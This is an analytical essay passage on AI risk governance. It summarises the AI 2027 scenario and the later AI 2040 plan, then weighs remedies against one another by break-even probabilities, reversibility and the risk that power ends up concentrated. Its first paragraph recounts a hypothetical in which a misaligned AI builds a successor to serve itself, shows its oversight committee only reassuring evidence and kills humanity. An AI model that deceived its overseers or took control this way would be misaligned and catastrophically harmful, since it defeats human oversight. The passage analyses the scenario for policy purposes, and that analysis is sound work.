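TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) describes one ending in which the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 remains misaligned and designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because his side is winning. The AI eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon.

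In the other ending, the United States centralizes its computing power and brings outside researchers into OpenBrain. The company switches to systems whose reasoning people can read, which lets it catch misalignment as it appears. It then builds a superintelligence aligned with the Oversight Committee. Humans keep control of AI, but a small group of executives and officials controls humanity's most powerful technology.

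The committee is the weak point in both endings. It fails to stop the race in the first, and although it stops the race in the second, nothing guarantees that its members will share their power. Spreading command of the AI among courts, legislators and other countries would address this concentration of power, but these groups would have to agree before anyone could act in an emergency.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that *AI 2027* is meant as an accurate prediction, not a recommendation. The story cannot show how likely either of its endings is, but it does show that merging computing power and government oversight can reduce the risk of misalignment while also making it easier to seize power.

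The same team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan meant to avoid both endings. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified agreement to prevent AI systems from improving themselves at runaway speed. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade in which people work on alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would continue to develop AI slowly, so the plan limits racing without creating a single project.

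The plan depends on an agreement that lasts for more than a decade, even though better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous system needs. Rodriguez and Cox also say that even with this slowdown, economic growth would roughly double every year. Growth that fast could change the balance of power quickly and give a declining state a reason to attack.

### Choosing when effects conflict

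When a remedy lowers one risk and raises another, it is often easier to find the break-even point than to estimate either effect precisely. In the merged project example, merging was worthwhile only if the chance of an AI takeover was above 30%. Someone who puts that chance at 5% or 80% can decide without knowing it exactly, but someone who puts it at 25% should look for a different remedy or better evidence.

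It also matters whether people can undo a remedy that goes wrong. Governments can set a limit on computing power that expires after three years unless they renew it. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, and a merged project with enough power could refuse to be broken up. When the estimates are poor, a reversible measure with a smaller expected benefit may be better.

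A government considering a new power should imagine it in the hands of the worst leader who might plausibly inherit it. A system that reads everyone's messages to look for dangerous AI projects would greatly help a dictator find dissidents, while inspections of a few hundred large data centres would help little. If both could detect the same projects, the inspections would be much safer.

Some remedies work even if only one side adopts them, or if both adopt them imperfectly. An American company can accept an outside audit whatever China does. But a limit on computing power may achieve little if one major power refuses to join, and it may leave the countries that comply vulnerable to the one that doesn't. Governments therefore need stronger evidence that others will cooperate before they rely on such a limit.

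A second measure can sometimes offset the harm done by the first. For example, outside audits for hidden loyalties would make a merged project less dangerous, but only if independent auditors were in place before the project became powerful. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and the merger should wait until someone can answer that.

Forethought recommends working to prevent secret loyalties and improve computer security because both are useful whether there is one project or several. These measures would also leave fewer people worse off than a merger or a world government would. But neither would do much to slow a race, so a government that adopted only remedies without serious drawbacks might leave one of the main causes of danger unaddressed.
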